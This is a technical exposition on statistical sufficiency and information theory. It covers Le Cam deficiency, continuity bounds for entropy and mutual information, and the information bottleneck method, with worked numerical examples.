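The vote and the occasionally blank report lose the same number of bits, but the blank report does more harm in the worst case. Adding the second reading to the first does not reduce the deficiency, because the worst problem in both cases is guessing θ. The best guess from one or two readings is wrong with probability 0.1, compared with 0.028 from all three. The second reading does help someone who can decline to guess, but the deficiency doesn't reflect this because it measures only the loss on the worst problem.

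Small miscalibrations have as little effect on this measure as they do on the error measured in bits. If the third instrument errs with probability 0.09, the deficiency of S is about 0.001.

### Converting between bits and deficiency

If T loses ε nats, that is also the average over the prior of D(P_θ||P̃_θ), where P̃_θ is the distribution of data simulated from P(x|T). Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation error at each θ by √(D(P_θ||P̃_θ)/2), and because the square root is concave,

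Σ π(θ) TV(P_θ, P̃_θ) ≤ √(ε/2).

For the vote, this bound is again 0.127, more than six times the deficiency. The bound is this loose because Pinsker's inequality overstates this simulator's error by a factor of about three, and that error is itself twice the error of the best simulator.

This bounds the average error, while deficiency concerns the worst θ. Each divergence D(P_θ||P̃_θ) is at most ε/π(θ), so the deficiency is at most √(ε/(2π_min)), where π_min is the smallest prior probability of any θ. This gives 0.18 for the vote, though by symmetry the bound of 0.127 holds for both values of θ. If θ and X take finitely many values and T loses at most ε nats under every prior, the minimax result for the worst prior removes π_min from the bound, leaving √(ε/2).

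Converting a bound on deficiency into a bound on lost bits requires a limit on the number of possible values. Let θ be a string of 1,000 fair bits. The data reveal the whole string with probability 0.01 and are blank otherwise, and T is a constant. Always simulating a blank gives an error of 0.01 for every θ, so T is 0.01-sufficient. However, T loses 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 bits of information about θ. If losses lie between 0 and 1, using T instead of the data raises the expected loss by at most 0.01, but log loss has no such limit. A forecaster who sees only T incurs a log loss of 1,000 bits even when the data would have revealed the string. Lengthening the string increases the number of lost bits without limit, while the deficiency never exceeds 0.01.

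If θ has only M possible values, a bound does exist. Let X̃ be data simulated from T with an error of at most δ. By data processing, T carries at least as much information about θ as X̃ does, so

I(θ;X|T) = I(θ;X) − I(θ;T) ≤ I(θ;X) − I(θ;X̃).

Because the joint distributions of (θ,X) and (θ,X̃) are within δ of each other, a continuity bound used in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) limits the loss to δ log₂ M + 2h(δ) bits, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin with bias δ. This limit is 10.16 bits for the 1,000-bit string, close to the true loss of 10, and 0.30 bits for the vote, about six times the true loss.

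### Large samples

A statistic that is not sufficient at any sample size can become nearly sufficient as the sample grows. Mariucci calls a statistic asymptotically sufficient when the deficiency tends to zero.

If we discard 100 of 10,000 normal observations with unknown mean θ and variance 1, a simulator can treat the average of the remaining 9,900 as the average of a full sample and draw 10,000 new observations that have this average. The distribution of a normal sample given its average does not depend on θ, so the only error is that the average has a variance of 1/9,900 instead of 1/10,000. The total variation error is about 0.0024 for every θ. Keeping the 9,900 observations and simulating only the missing 100 from their predictive distribution would give a larger error, about 0.03, because the simulated observations would cluster around the average of the others instead of the true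 mean. Under a nearly flat prior, discarding the 100 observations loses about 0.007 bits of information about θ, from which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.05.

Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2016), in *The Le Cam distance between density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white noise*, cite a general result by Mammen that, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, adding r observations to n changes the experiment by a Le Cam distance of order at most r/n.

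When the unknown is a whole function, the rates can be much slower. Suppose one draws n independent observations from an unknown density f on the interval from 0 to 1. In 1996 Nussbaum compared this with observing a continuous path that has slope 2√f(t) at time t, plus white noise of size 1/√n. The path model is often easier to analyze. If the densities stay above some positive constant and are smooth enough, the Le Cam distance between the two models tends to zero, so a rule that works for one has a counterpart with nearly the same risk in the other. Ray and Schmidt-Hieber found how fast the distance shrinks. If f can change by at most a constant times |x − y|^β between x and y, with β above 1/2 and at most 1, the distance is of order

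n^(−(2β−1)/(4β+2)).

For β = 1, the distance shrinks at the rate n^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many observations. The proof of the lower bound uses a decision problem on which the two models have different risks, just as the option of declining to guess gave a lower bound for the vote.

A statistic can preserve all the Fisher information in the data without being sufficient. Fisher information, a classical measure of how much data reveal about a parameter θ, is the average squared derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. For a large sample of size n, its inverse divided by n is the variance of the best estimators. A sufficient statistic preserves Fisher information, and statisticians long believed that only a sufficient statistic does, but Kagan and Shepp found a counterexample in 2005. *A Note on Insufficiency and the Preservation of Fisher Information*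 (Pollard, 2011) gives a simpler version and uses Le Cam's theory to explain it.

In Pollard's version, one tosses a fair coin to get a sign z = ±1, draws w > 0 from the density ½w²e^(−w), and observes z together with y = θ + zw. The sign shows whether θ lies below or above y, which cannot be determined from y alone, so y is not sufficient. Yet the Fisher information is 1 per observation with or without the sign. The density of w vanishes so quickly at zero that y falls between θ and θ + t with probability only about t³/12, too small to affect the Fisher information, which depends only on effects of order t².

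With n observations, the y values give an estimate of θ accurate to within about n^(−1/2). The observation nearest θ is typically much further away, at about n^(−1/3), so comparing each y with the estimate recovers all the signs with high probability. These reconstructed signs provide a simulator, and Pollard roughly calculates that the Le Cam distance between the samples with and without signs falls like exp(−Cn^(1/3)) for some constant C.

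### Averages in place of the worst case

If θ has a known distribution, averaging the simulation error over θ can make more sense than taking its worst value. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) gives this reason for using an expected divergence when the unknown is a random message. Van Rooyen averages the total variation error over a prior and shows that this average governs the increase in average risk for that prior.

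Banerjee and colleagues also replace total variation with KL divergence. Their weighted deficiency is

min_K Σ π(θ) D(Q_θ||K P_θ).

For the majority vote and the fair prior, the weighted deficiency is 0.024 bits, about half of I(θ;X|T), which is 0.047 bits. It is smaller because K may again produce strings that contradict the vote, whereas the calculation of I(θ;X|T) draws only strings that agree with it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information is in general an upper bound on the weighted deficiency, and that if the weighted deficiency is at most ε bits, the average risk for losses between 0 and 1 increases by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2). For the vote this bound is 0.091, which is better than 0.127 but still well above 0.019.

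The same paper studies unique information, the information about a variable S that Y provides and Z does not. It is the smallest value of I(S;Y|Z) over all joint distributions with the same (S,Y) and (S,Z) marginals. It lies between I(S;Y) − I(S;Z) and I(S;Y|Z). If S is the parameter, Y the data and Z a statistic of the data, these bounds are equal, so the unique information is the number of bits about the parameter that the statistic loses. When Y and Z come from two separate instruments, it is often smaller than I(S;Y|Z), because it excludes information available only from Y and Z together.

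Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, apply a related measure to classifiers that encode an input and then decode it into a prediction. For a given decoder, they choose the encoder that brings the predictions closest to the true label probabilities in average KL divergence. The remaining divergence equals the extra log loss from having to use that decoder. This measure randomizes the decoder's input, while Le Cam's randomizes an experiment's output, and the two can disagree. Suppose one channel transmits a fair bit but erases it with probability 1/6, and a second channel takes the first's output and erases any surviving bit with probability 1/5, so that it loses the bit a third of the time. Anyone who sees either output knows the bit exactly or not at all, so the input-side deficiency is zero. But the second channel carries 1/6 bit less information, and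 its Le Cam deficiency relative to the first is 1/12.

### Which measure to use

Deficiency gives a stronger guarantee for decisions with bounded losses, because a large error at one value of θ counts in full even if that value has a small prior probability. The guarantee does not cover unbounded losses such as log loss, and the decision problem that determines the deficiency may never arise in practice.

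The main difficulty is computing this error. Mariucci notes that exact values are rare. When all the sets are finite, linear programming can find the best simulator, as van Rooyen shows for the averaged version, but the program has an unknown for every pair of a value of T and a value of X. A hundred yes-or-no readings have 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so at that size the method works only if symmetries in the problem make the program smaller. In practice, people often settle for bounds. Any simulator gives an upper bound, and any decision problem gives a lower one.

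The KL slack is an average of log-likelihood ratios, which can be estimated from samples if the probabilities have known formulas. It also obeys a chain rule that splits it into one term per variable, and deficiency has no comparable rule. An argument with many conditions is therefore easier if the errors stay in bits or nats and only the total is converted to a bound on risk. The conversion takes a square root, so a small bound on risk requires a much smaller slack. For losses between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average risk rises by at most 0.01 only if the total slack is at most 0.0002 nats.

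## How much can entropy and mutual information change when a distribution changes slightly?

Pinsker's inequality converts an error in bits into an error in probability, but often one needs the opposite conversion. For example, an analyst may know that a fitted model gives every event nearly the right probability, and want to know how far the model's entropies can be from the true ones. A continuity bound limits how much an entropy or mutual information can change when the distribution changes by a given distance.

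### The sharp bound for entropy

Let P and Q be distributions on the same A outcomes, with a total variation distance of at most δ. If δ is at most 1 − 1/A, then

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ δ log(A − 1) + h(δ),

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin with bias δ. For larger δ the limit is log A, the most by which any two entropies on A outcomes can differ. Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, attribute the inequality to Csiszár. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, traces it to Zhang and gives a short proof.

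The proof uses a coupling, which generates two variables together so that X has distribution P and X′ has distribution Q. The best coupling makes them agree as often as possible. The two distributions overlap by Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = 1 − TV(P,Q). With that probability, X and X′ take the same value x, chosen with probability proportional to min(P(x), Q(x)). Otherwise, X takes a value where P exceeds Q and X′ takes one where Q exceeds P, each with probability proportional to the excess. X and X′ then differ with probability exactly TV(P,Q).

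Subtracting H(X′) from H(X) gives

H(P) − H(Q) = H(X|X′) − H(X′|X) ≤ H(X|X′).

If we use X′ as a guess of X, the guess is wrong with probability TV(P,Q), so Fano's inequality gives H(X|X′) ≤ TV·log(A − 1) + h(TV). This bound increases with TV up to 1 − 1/A, so δ can replace TV when δ ≤ 1 − 1/A. Exchanging P and Q bounds the entropy difference in the other direction, and therefore its absolute value.

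No smaller bound is possible from δ and A alone. Let Q always produce the first outcome, and let P produce it with probability 1 − δ and each of the other A − 1 outcomes with probability δ/(A − 1). The distance between P and Q is δ, H(Q) is zero, and H(P) is exactly δ log(A − 1) + h(δ).

For a variable of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the bound is 10.08 bits. The extreme case is a source that outputs 1,000 zeros 99% of the time and a random other string the rest of the time. No event's probability differs by more than 0.01 from its probability under a source that always outputs zeros, but the entropy is 10 bits higher. Guaranteeing the entropy of a 1,000-bit variable to within 0.1 bits requires a total variation distance below about 0.0001.

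Sason warns that authors differ on whether to halve the L1 distance, Σ|P(x) − Q(x)|. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (Majumdar, 2026), a paper on the computability of channel capacity, uses the formula above but takes δ to be a limit on the unhalved distance. The result is true but nearly twice as large as necessary. In the example, the L1 distance is 0.02, so the formula gives 20.1 bits instead of 10.1. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, taking a total variation distance of 0.01 for an L1 distance and halving it, will get a false limit of about 5 bits.

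### Conditional entropy

Adding separate bounds on the changes in H(X,Y) and H(Y) can give a loose bound on the change in H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). For example, if X is one bit and Y is 1,000 bits, the bound at δ = 0.01 is about 20 bits, although H(X|Y) can never exceed 1 bit.

Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that the bound for ordinary entropy also holds for conditional entropy:

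|H(X|Y)_P − H(X|Y)_Q| ≤ δ log(A − 1) + h(δ).

Here δ is an upper limit on the distance between the joint distributions, A is the number of values of X alone, and the range of δ is the same. For the single bit X, the limit is now 0.081 bits. A typical change is smaller. For example, recalibrating the third noisy instrument also moves the joint distribution by 0.01, but it lowers the entropy of the instrument's reading given θ by only 0.033 bits.

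The bound doesn't depend on the number of values of Y because H(X|Y) is an average of the entropies H(X|Y = y). Each of these lies between 0 and log A, so their average does too, however many values Y has. Alhejji and Smith's proof groups outcomes by their value of Y. Within each group, it shifts probability until Y determines X under one of the two distributions, without shrinking the entropy gap or increasing the distance between the distributions. It then averages the groups together, so that Y no longer carries any information about X, and applies the bound for ordinary entropy.

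The blocks matter because relabeling the joint outcomes can change conditional entropy but not ordinary entropy. *Some Problems Concerning Quantum Channels and Entropies* (Alhejji, 2023) gives the example of two fair bits X and Y that are always equal, so H(X|Y) = 0. Swapping the labels of two of the four joint outcomes can make Y constant while X stays fair, which raises H(X|Y) to 1 bit.

In July 2026, Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy*, published a shorter proof that avoids the blocks. It is easiest to follow as an argument about codes. Define

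R(x|y) = (1 − δ)Q(x|y) + δ(1 − Q(x|y))/(A − 1).

We sample from R by drawing x from Q and then, with probability δ, replacing it with one of the other A − 1 values at random. We then encode X given Y with the ideal code for R, which has length log 1/R(x|y). The result follows from three facts.

1. No code beats the conditional entropy, so H(X|Y)_P is at most the average code length under P.
2. R(x|y) always lies between δ/(A − 1) and 1 − δ, so code lengths vary by at most log[(A − 1)(1 − δ)/δ]. The average length under P therefore exceeds the average under Q by at most δ times this amount.
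3. R is at least (1 − δ)Q, so the average length under Q exceeds H(X|Y)_Q by at most log 1/(1 − δ).

Adding the two excesses gives δ log(A − 1) + h(δ). The coder already knows Y, so the number of values Y can take does not appear in the sum. The argument also works when Y has infinitely many values, a case that Alhejji and Smith left open.

### Conditional mutual information

Bluhm, Capel and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity of quantum entropic quantities via almost convexity*, write conditional mutual information as a difference of conditional entropies,

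I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z).

Each term moves by at most δ log(A − 1) + h(δ), so by the triangle inequality the conditional mutual information moves by at most

2δ log(A − 1) + 2h(δ).

Since I(X;Z|Y) is symmetric in X and Z, A can be the number of values of X or of Z, whichever is smaller. Majumdar instead writes I(X;Z|Y) as H(X,Y) + H(Z,Y) − H(Y) − H(X,Y,Z) and bounds each term. This proves that I(X;Z|Y) is continuous, which is all Majumdar needs, but the resulting bound grows with the number of values of Y.

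For large alphabets one can do better than both by treating the information as a single quantity. As in the coupling, write P as a mixture of a shared part U, with weight 1 − δ, and a separate part V, with weight δ. Write Q in the same way with U and W. Let J record which part a sample came from. J has an entropy of h(δ), so conditioning on it as well changes I(X;Z|Y) by at most h(δ) in either direction, under P and under Q. With J known, the shared parts contribute equally, and the separate parts contribute between 0 and δ log A each. The total change is therefore at most

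δ log A + 2h(δ)

for δ up to 1/2. This is the form of the bound that Banerjee and colleagues apply to deficiency. The table gives the three limits at δ = 0.01, with all distances in total variation.

| Sizes of the variables | Four entropies | Two conditional entropies | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z have 1,000 bits each | 80.3 bits | 20.2 bits | 10.2 bits |
| X and Z have 1 bit, Y has 1,000 | 40.4 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.17 bits |

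In the second row the cruder method allows a change of 40 bits in a quantity that never exceeds 1.

This gives a partial converse to Pinsker's inequality. If P is within δ of some distribution Q under which X and Z are exactly independent given Y, then I(X;Z|Y) under P is at most δ log A + 2h(δ). The factor log A is necessary. If X and Z are always zero under Q, and under P they switch together to a uniformly random nonzero value with probability δ, the information rises from zero to δ log(A − 1) + h(δ).

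### Infinite alphabets

Because the bound grows with log A, it gives no finite limit when the number of outcomes is infinite. Entropy is discontinuous in that case. Consider a source that is silent with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise sends n random bits. As n grows, the source approaches permanent silence in total variation, but its entropy never falls below 1 bit. If it sends n² bits instead, the entropy tends to infinity.

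Shannon's information measures are also discontinuous under KL divergence (relative entropy), as the 2018 paper *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* recalls. In the example, the KL divergence from permanent silence to the noisy source is log(1/(1 − 1/n)), which tends to zero while the entropy gap stays above 1 bit.

Fano's inequality fails for the same reason, since a rare error can take many bits to describe. Becker, Datta and Jabbour (2021), in *From Classical to Quantum*, point out that on an infinite alphabet H(X|Y) can stay above zero even as the probability of a wrong guess tends to zero.

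They restore continuity by limiting the mean. If P and Q are distributions on 0, 1, 2, … with means of at most E, then for δ up to E/(E + 1)

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ h(δ) + E·h(δ/E).

With a mean of at most 100 and δ = 0.01, the entropy can change by at most 0.23 bits. The proof again combines a coupling with a version of Fano's inequality. On an event of probability δ, the variable can average at most about E/δ. The geometric distribution has the largest entropy for a given mean, roughly the logarithm of that mean, so the event contributes at most about δ log(E/δ), which goes to zero as δ does. The bound is attained when one variable is always zero and the other is zero with probability 1 − δ and otherwise one plus a geometric variable.

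*Optimal continuity bound for the von Neumann entropy under energy constraints* (Becker, Datta and colleagues, 2024) extends this to every δ and to limits on the average of other functions f(X), such as the second moment or, in physics, the energy. It also gives a one-sided version that bounds H(P) − H(Q) from above and requires only P to satisfy the constraint. This is useful when Q is a model whose tails nobody has checked.

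The function f must grow fast enough for the sum of e^(−βf(x)) over all x to be finite for every β > 0. For example, limiting the average length of a message in bits is not enough. A source that sends E/δ random bits with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, has an average message length of E, and its entropy stays above E however small δ becomes.

Sason bounds the entropy difference without a moment constraint when P has finitely many outcomes and Q may have infinitely many. Suppose the outcomes of Q from the Mth onward contribute at most μ to Q's entropy. If M is larger than the number of outcomes of P and at least 1/(1 − δ), the entropies differ by at most δ log(M − 1) + h(δ) + μ. Sason applies this bound to the number of rare events that occur among many possible ones. That number has a finite range, but people often approximate it by a Poisson variable, whose range is infinite.

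### Using more than one distance

On a finite alphabet, the general bound can be far larger than the actual change in entropy. If the last of 1,000 fair random bits is biased so that it equals 1 with probability 0.51, the total variation distance is 0.01, as in the earlier example. The entropy falls by only 0.0003 bits, while the bound is 10.08 bits.

The two examples differ in how concentrated the change is. Sason measures this with the local distance, the largest difference in probability at any single outcome. If β is the local distance divided by the total variation distance, then

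|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ δ log(βA − 1) + h(δ),

where δ is now the exact total variation distance. When all the change in one direction falls on a single outcome, β = 1 and the bound is the old one. For the biased bit, β is 2/A, the logarithm vanishes and the limit is 0.081 bits. If the two probabilities of each outcome are also within a factor of 2 of each other, Sason subtracts a further 2δ bits, which leaves 0.061.

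Sason's bound is exact only when the total variation distance is a whole-number multiple of the local distance. Jabbour and Datta found the exact limit on the entropy difference for every ratio of the two distances. For four outcomes, a total variation distance of 0.3 and a local distance of 0.2, the original bound gives 1.36 bits, Sason's gives 1.10 and Jabbour and Datta's gives 0.91. The distributions (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) and (0.467, 0.233, 0.15, 0.15) differ in entropy by 0.91 bits.

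### What the quantum results add

Much of this work began with the von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of Shannon's. Fannes proved the first continuity bound for it in 1973, and Audenaert later found the sharp one, which is the classical formula with the dimension of the system in place of A. For conditional entropy, Alicki and Fannes found a bound in 2004 that does not depend on the size of the conditioning system, and Winter improved it to

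2δ log d + (1 + δ)·h(δ/(1 + δ)),

where d is the dimension of the conditioned system. The factor of 2 appears because quantum conditional entropy can be negative and runs from −log d to log d. Classical conditional entropy has half that range, so the same method gives δ log A plus the same second term. For the 1,000-bit variable this is only 0.0001 bits above the sharp limit. Sharpness matters more for small alphabets: with a single bit and δ = 0.01, Winter's method gives 0.091 bits and the sharp bound 0.081.

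Berta and colleagues proved Wilde's conjecture that the sharp limit in the quantum case is δ log(d² − 1) + h(δ) for δ up to 1 − 1/d². They developed the key idea by adapting Alhejji and Smith's proof of the classical case, with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

Tan and Tan (2026), in *Fully quantum fidelity-based entropic continuity bounds*, replace total variation with an angle Λ, whose cosine is the fidelity. For classical distributions the fidelity is Σ√(P(x)Q(x)), or 1 − Hel²/2. When X is classical, their bound on the change in H(X|Y) is

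2Λ ln(√A + √(A − 1)) nats.

Tan and Tan's bound is proportional to the distance Λ, whereas the h(δ) term in the total variation bound shrinks more slowly than δ. This helps when we start from a small KL divergence and X has few values. A KL divergence of 0.0002 nats limits Λ to 0.0141 and δ to 0.01. If X is a single bit, Tan and Tan's bound is then 0.036 bits, compared with 0.081 from total variation. If X is 1,000 bits long, their bound is 14.2 bits, which is worse than the 10.1 from total variation.

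### When to use these bounds

Continuity bounds are the right tool when all we know is that two distributions assign similar probabilities to events. Alhejji and Smith give the example of a distribution estimated from data, and a simulator with a known Le Cam deficiency is another. The bounds are also useful when a quantity is easy to compute only for a special class of distributions and the true distribution is close to that class. They work best for variables with few values, or when there is a bound on a moment or on the local distance.

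If the assumptions and the conclusion are both in bits, going through total variation can give a much weaker bound than working in bits throughout. Suppose that X has 1,000 bits, I(X;Z|Y) is 0.0002 nats, or 0.0003 bits, and we want to bound I(f(X);Z|Y) for some function f. The data processing inequality gives a bound of 0.0003 bits. If we go through total variation instead, Pinsker's inequality places P within 0.01 in total variation of an exactly conditionally independent distribution, and the continuity bound then gives 10.2 bits if f(X) also has about 1,000 bits. The second bound is about 35,000 times larger.

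The loss can be greater still for a graph with many variables. The graph's KL slack has a continuity bound on a finite alphabet, because it equals

Σ H(Xᵢ|X_pa(i)) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ),

and every term is continuous. But each variable brings its own h(δ). Take 1,000 bits that are always zero, and compare them with 1,000 bits that all switch to one together with probability 0.01. The first distribution satisfies the graph with no arrows exactly. The second is only 0.01 away in total variation, but its slack is 80.7 bits, close to the 91 bits that the continuity bounds allow.

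## What does the information bottleneck trade away?

The measures so far apply to a statistic that has already been chosen. The information bottleneck is a method for choosing one. It looks for a statistic T that keeps as much relevant information as possible for its size. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give speech as an example. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording, but nobody can list in advance which features of the sound matter. They therefore choose a second variable Y, such as the transcript, and define the relevant information in X as the information it provides about Y.

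An encoder p(t|x) computes T from X, perhaps randomly. The bottleneck problem is to choose the encoder that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Since Y→X→T is a Markov chain, I(T;Y) falls short of the fixed quantity I(X;Y) by I(X;Y|T), so the problem is the same as minimizing

I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T).

If Y is the parameter, I(X;Y|T) is the sufficiency error in bits. The other term, the rate, measures how much T retains about the data, and it equals H(T) when T is deterministic. The multiplier β is the number of bits of rate worth accepting to avoid losing one bit about Y. The bottleneck curve gives the largest possible I(T;Y) for each rate, so we can use it to judge how close a statistic comes to minimal sufficiency.

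If T has no sufficiency error, X and Y are independent given T. Common information matters for whether natural latents exist, and it concerns variables that also make X and Y conditionally independent but may depend on both X and Y.

### The zero-error end

Suppose X and Y take finitely many values, and let M(x) be the posterior distribution p(y|x). M is a minimal sufficient statistic. If I(X;Y|T) = 0, all data points that can produce the same t have the same posterior, so T determines M. Therefore

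I(X;T) = I(X;M) + I(X;T|M) = H(M) + I(X;T|M) ≥ H(M).

No encoder without error has a rate below H(M), the rate of M itself. An encoder reaches this rate only if T carries no information about X beyond M, so T must be a relabeling of M, possibly with unrelated random digits attached. In *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, Shamir, Sabato and Tishby prove the result for deterministic statistics using the Fisher–Neyman factorization.

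A sufficient statistic M also preserves the rest of the curve. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, takes any encoder and averages it over all data points that share a value of M. The averaged encoder has the same I(T;Y), and its rate is lower by exactly I(X;T|M). For the three noisy instruments, replacing the eight strings of readings with S, the number of ones, therefore gives the same curve.

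### The equations and the algorithm

To find the best encoder, let r(t) be any distribution over the labels and q(y|t) any set of predictions, one for each label. Define

F = Σ p(x)p(t|x) log[p(t|x)/r(t)] + β Σ p(x)p(t|x) D(p(y|x)||q(y|t)),

with divergences in nats. The first sum is at least I(X;T), with equality when r is the true distribution of T. The second is at least I(X;Y|T), with equality when q gives the true predictions. Minimizing F over the encoder, r and q together therefore solves the bottleneck problem.

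Now hold r and q fixed. For each x, the contribution to F is the KL divergence from p(t|x) to a distribution proportional to r(t) exp[−βD(p(y|x)||q(y|t))], plus a constant. The best encoder equals that distribution, so the solution satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x)||p(y|t))] / Z(x),

p(t) = Σ p(x)p(t|x),

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x)p(x|t),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each data point mostly goes to the labels whose predictions about Y are close to its own. In ordinary lossy compression, the user has to supply a measure of distortion. Here KL divergence takes that role because it follows from the problem.

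The equations give an algorithm:

1. Choose β, a number of labels and a random encoder.
2. Compute the distribution of the labels, p(t).
3. Compute what each label predicts, p(y|t).
4. Reassign every x using the first equation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until F stops falling.

Each step minimizes F over one of its arguments, so F never rises, and it cannot fall below zero. But F is convex only in each argument separately, so the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. For example, an encoder that ignores X satisfies the equations at every β, so a run that starts with such an encoder never changes it. In practice, people try many starting points. *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026), which applies a variant of the method, keeps the run with the highest mutual information. Tishby and colleagues suggest raising β gradually, using each solution as the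 start of the next run.

### The shape of the curve

The curve is concave because one can mix encoders. Suppose a biased coin chooses between encoders T₁ and T₂, and the output records which one was used. The coin is independent of X and Y, so the rate and I(T;Y) are both weighted averages of the values for T₁ and T₂. Every point on the line between two achievable points is therefore achievable. Recording the coin takes extra labels, but Hirche and Winter (2026) note in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* that if X has n values, n + 1 labels are always enough.

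For a given β, the solution lies where a line of slope 1/β touches the curve. The curve's slope is never above 1, because I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) by the data processing inequality, although Tishby and colleagues describe the curves as leaving the origin with infinite slope. If β is at most 1, a constant T is optimal.

As β grows past certain critical values, the best encoder starts to use more distinct labels. This happens because, when two labels have almost the same predictions, each round of the algorithm multiplies the difference between them by up to βρ², where ρ is the largest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y among the data with those labels. The labels merge again if βρ² is below 1 and separate if it is above 1.

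### The three readings on the plane

Let Y be the bit θ. The majority vote has a rate of 1 bit and carries 0.816 bits about θ. S has a rate of 1.84 bits and carries 0.862 bits about θ, which puts it at the zero-error end of the curve. The full set of readings has a rate of 2.27 bits, but 0.43 of those bits describe the order of the readings and add no information about θ. The first two readings have a rate of 1.68 bits and carry only 0.742 bits about θ, well below the curve.

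Solving the equations for noisy encoders gives the following points.

| β | Rate I(X;T), bits | I(T;θ), bits | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.11 | 0 | 0 | Constant |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.525 | Noisy vote |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.766 | Noisy vote |
| 4 to 13 | 1.00 | 0.816 | Majority vote, almost exactly |
| 16 | 1.36 | 0.841 | Vote with a noisy report of the margin |
| 30 | 1.74 | 0.860 | Vote with a less noisy report |
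| No limit | 1.84 | 0.862 | S |

The first critical value of β is 1/ρ² = 1/0.899 ≈ 1.11. At β = 1.2, the best encoder outputs the wrong side for 7% of unanimous votes and 11% of narrow ones. At this encoder's rate, flipping every vote with the same probability would give 0.522 bits about θ, and leaving the vote blank 40% of the time would give 0.49 bits.

The second critical value of β is about 13.2. Beyond the vote, each extra bit of rate therefore adds at most 1/13.2, or 0.076, bits about θ. Mixing the vote with S adds 0.055 bits per extra bit of rate, and the best noisy encoders fall between these two values. Between β ≈ 13.2 and 14.2, the vote is a local optimum. A run that starts with two nearly identical labels for each winning side falls back to the vote, although a better encoder exists.

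### Hard clusters

Someone who wants to sort data into groups may have no use for a random encoder. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replace the rate with the entropy of the labels and minimize

H(T) − β I(T;Y).

Penalizing H(T) instead of I(X;T) also penalizes the encoder's randomness, since H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X). The solution assigns each x to the single label t with the largest value of log p(t) − βD(p(y|x)||p(y|t)). On synthetic data, Strouse and Schwab found that the original and deterministic methods scored about equally well on the original objective, but the deterministic method did much better on the new one.

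For the three readings, the deterministic solution is a constant encoder for β up to 1.23, the vote for β up to about 18, and S above that. Deterministic encoders cannot reach the curve between these points. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that if the only limit is the number of labels, some deterministic encoder is optimal, because any random encoder is a mixture of deterministic ones and I(T;Y) is convex in the encoder. With two labels, no encoder of the readings carries more than the vote's 0.816 bits about θ.

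### The Gaussian case

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the curve has a closed form, which Chechik and colleagues found in 2005. Scale X to have variance 1 and let ρ be its correlation with Y. The best encoder is T = αX + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and

α² = (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²) if β > 1/ρ², and zero otherwise.

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, give a short derivation that takes the optimality of Gaussian encoders as known. With a = α², the rate is ½ log(1 + a) and

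I(T;Y) = ½ log[(1 + a)/(1 + (1 − ρ²)a)].

The derivative of I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) with respect to a has the same sign as 1 − βρ² + (1 − ρ²)a, which gives the formula for α². In terms of the rate r in bits, the curve is

I(T;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ²·2^(−2r)).

For ρ = 0.9, X carries 1.198 bits about Y. An encoder with a rate of 2 bits keeps 1.028 of them, and one with a rate of 4 bits keeps 1.186, an error of 0.012 bits. Keeping all 1.198 bits requires an infinite rate, because the minimal sufficient statistic is X itself, a real number with infinitely many digits.

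If X and Y are vectors, a linear change of coordinates splits the problem into separate pairs with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The encoder starts using pair i when β passes 1/ρᵢ². Changing β rescales the coordinates but does not change which ones matter.

### When Y is a function of X

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) object in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that solving the problem for many values of β, the usual way to trace the curve, fails if X determines Y. In that case the curve rises with slope 1 from the origin to the corner where the rate and I(T;Y) both equal H(Y), and is flat after that. A line with slope between 0 and 1 touches it only at the corner, so every β above 1 gives T = Y. At β = 1 every point on the rising segment is optimal, so the objective doesn't select one.

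Their repair is to square the rate and minimize

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

Let F(r) be the height of the curve at rate r. The optimum satisfies F′(r)/(2r) = 1/β. The left side is strictly decreasing on the rising part of the curve, even where F′ is constant, so each β gives one point. In the deterministic case, the solution's rate is β/2 until it reaches the corner. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, extend this to a family of convex penalties and derive the multiplier for a desired rate when the shape of the curve is known.

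Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on images of handwritten digits. Optimizing the original objective produced only three kinds of solution near the curve: no compression, one cluster for each of the ten digits, and a single cluster for everything. Optimizing the squared objective also produced solutions with six and three clusters.

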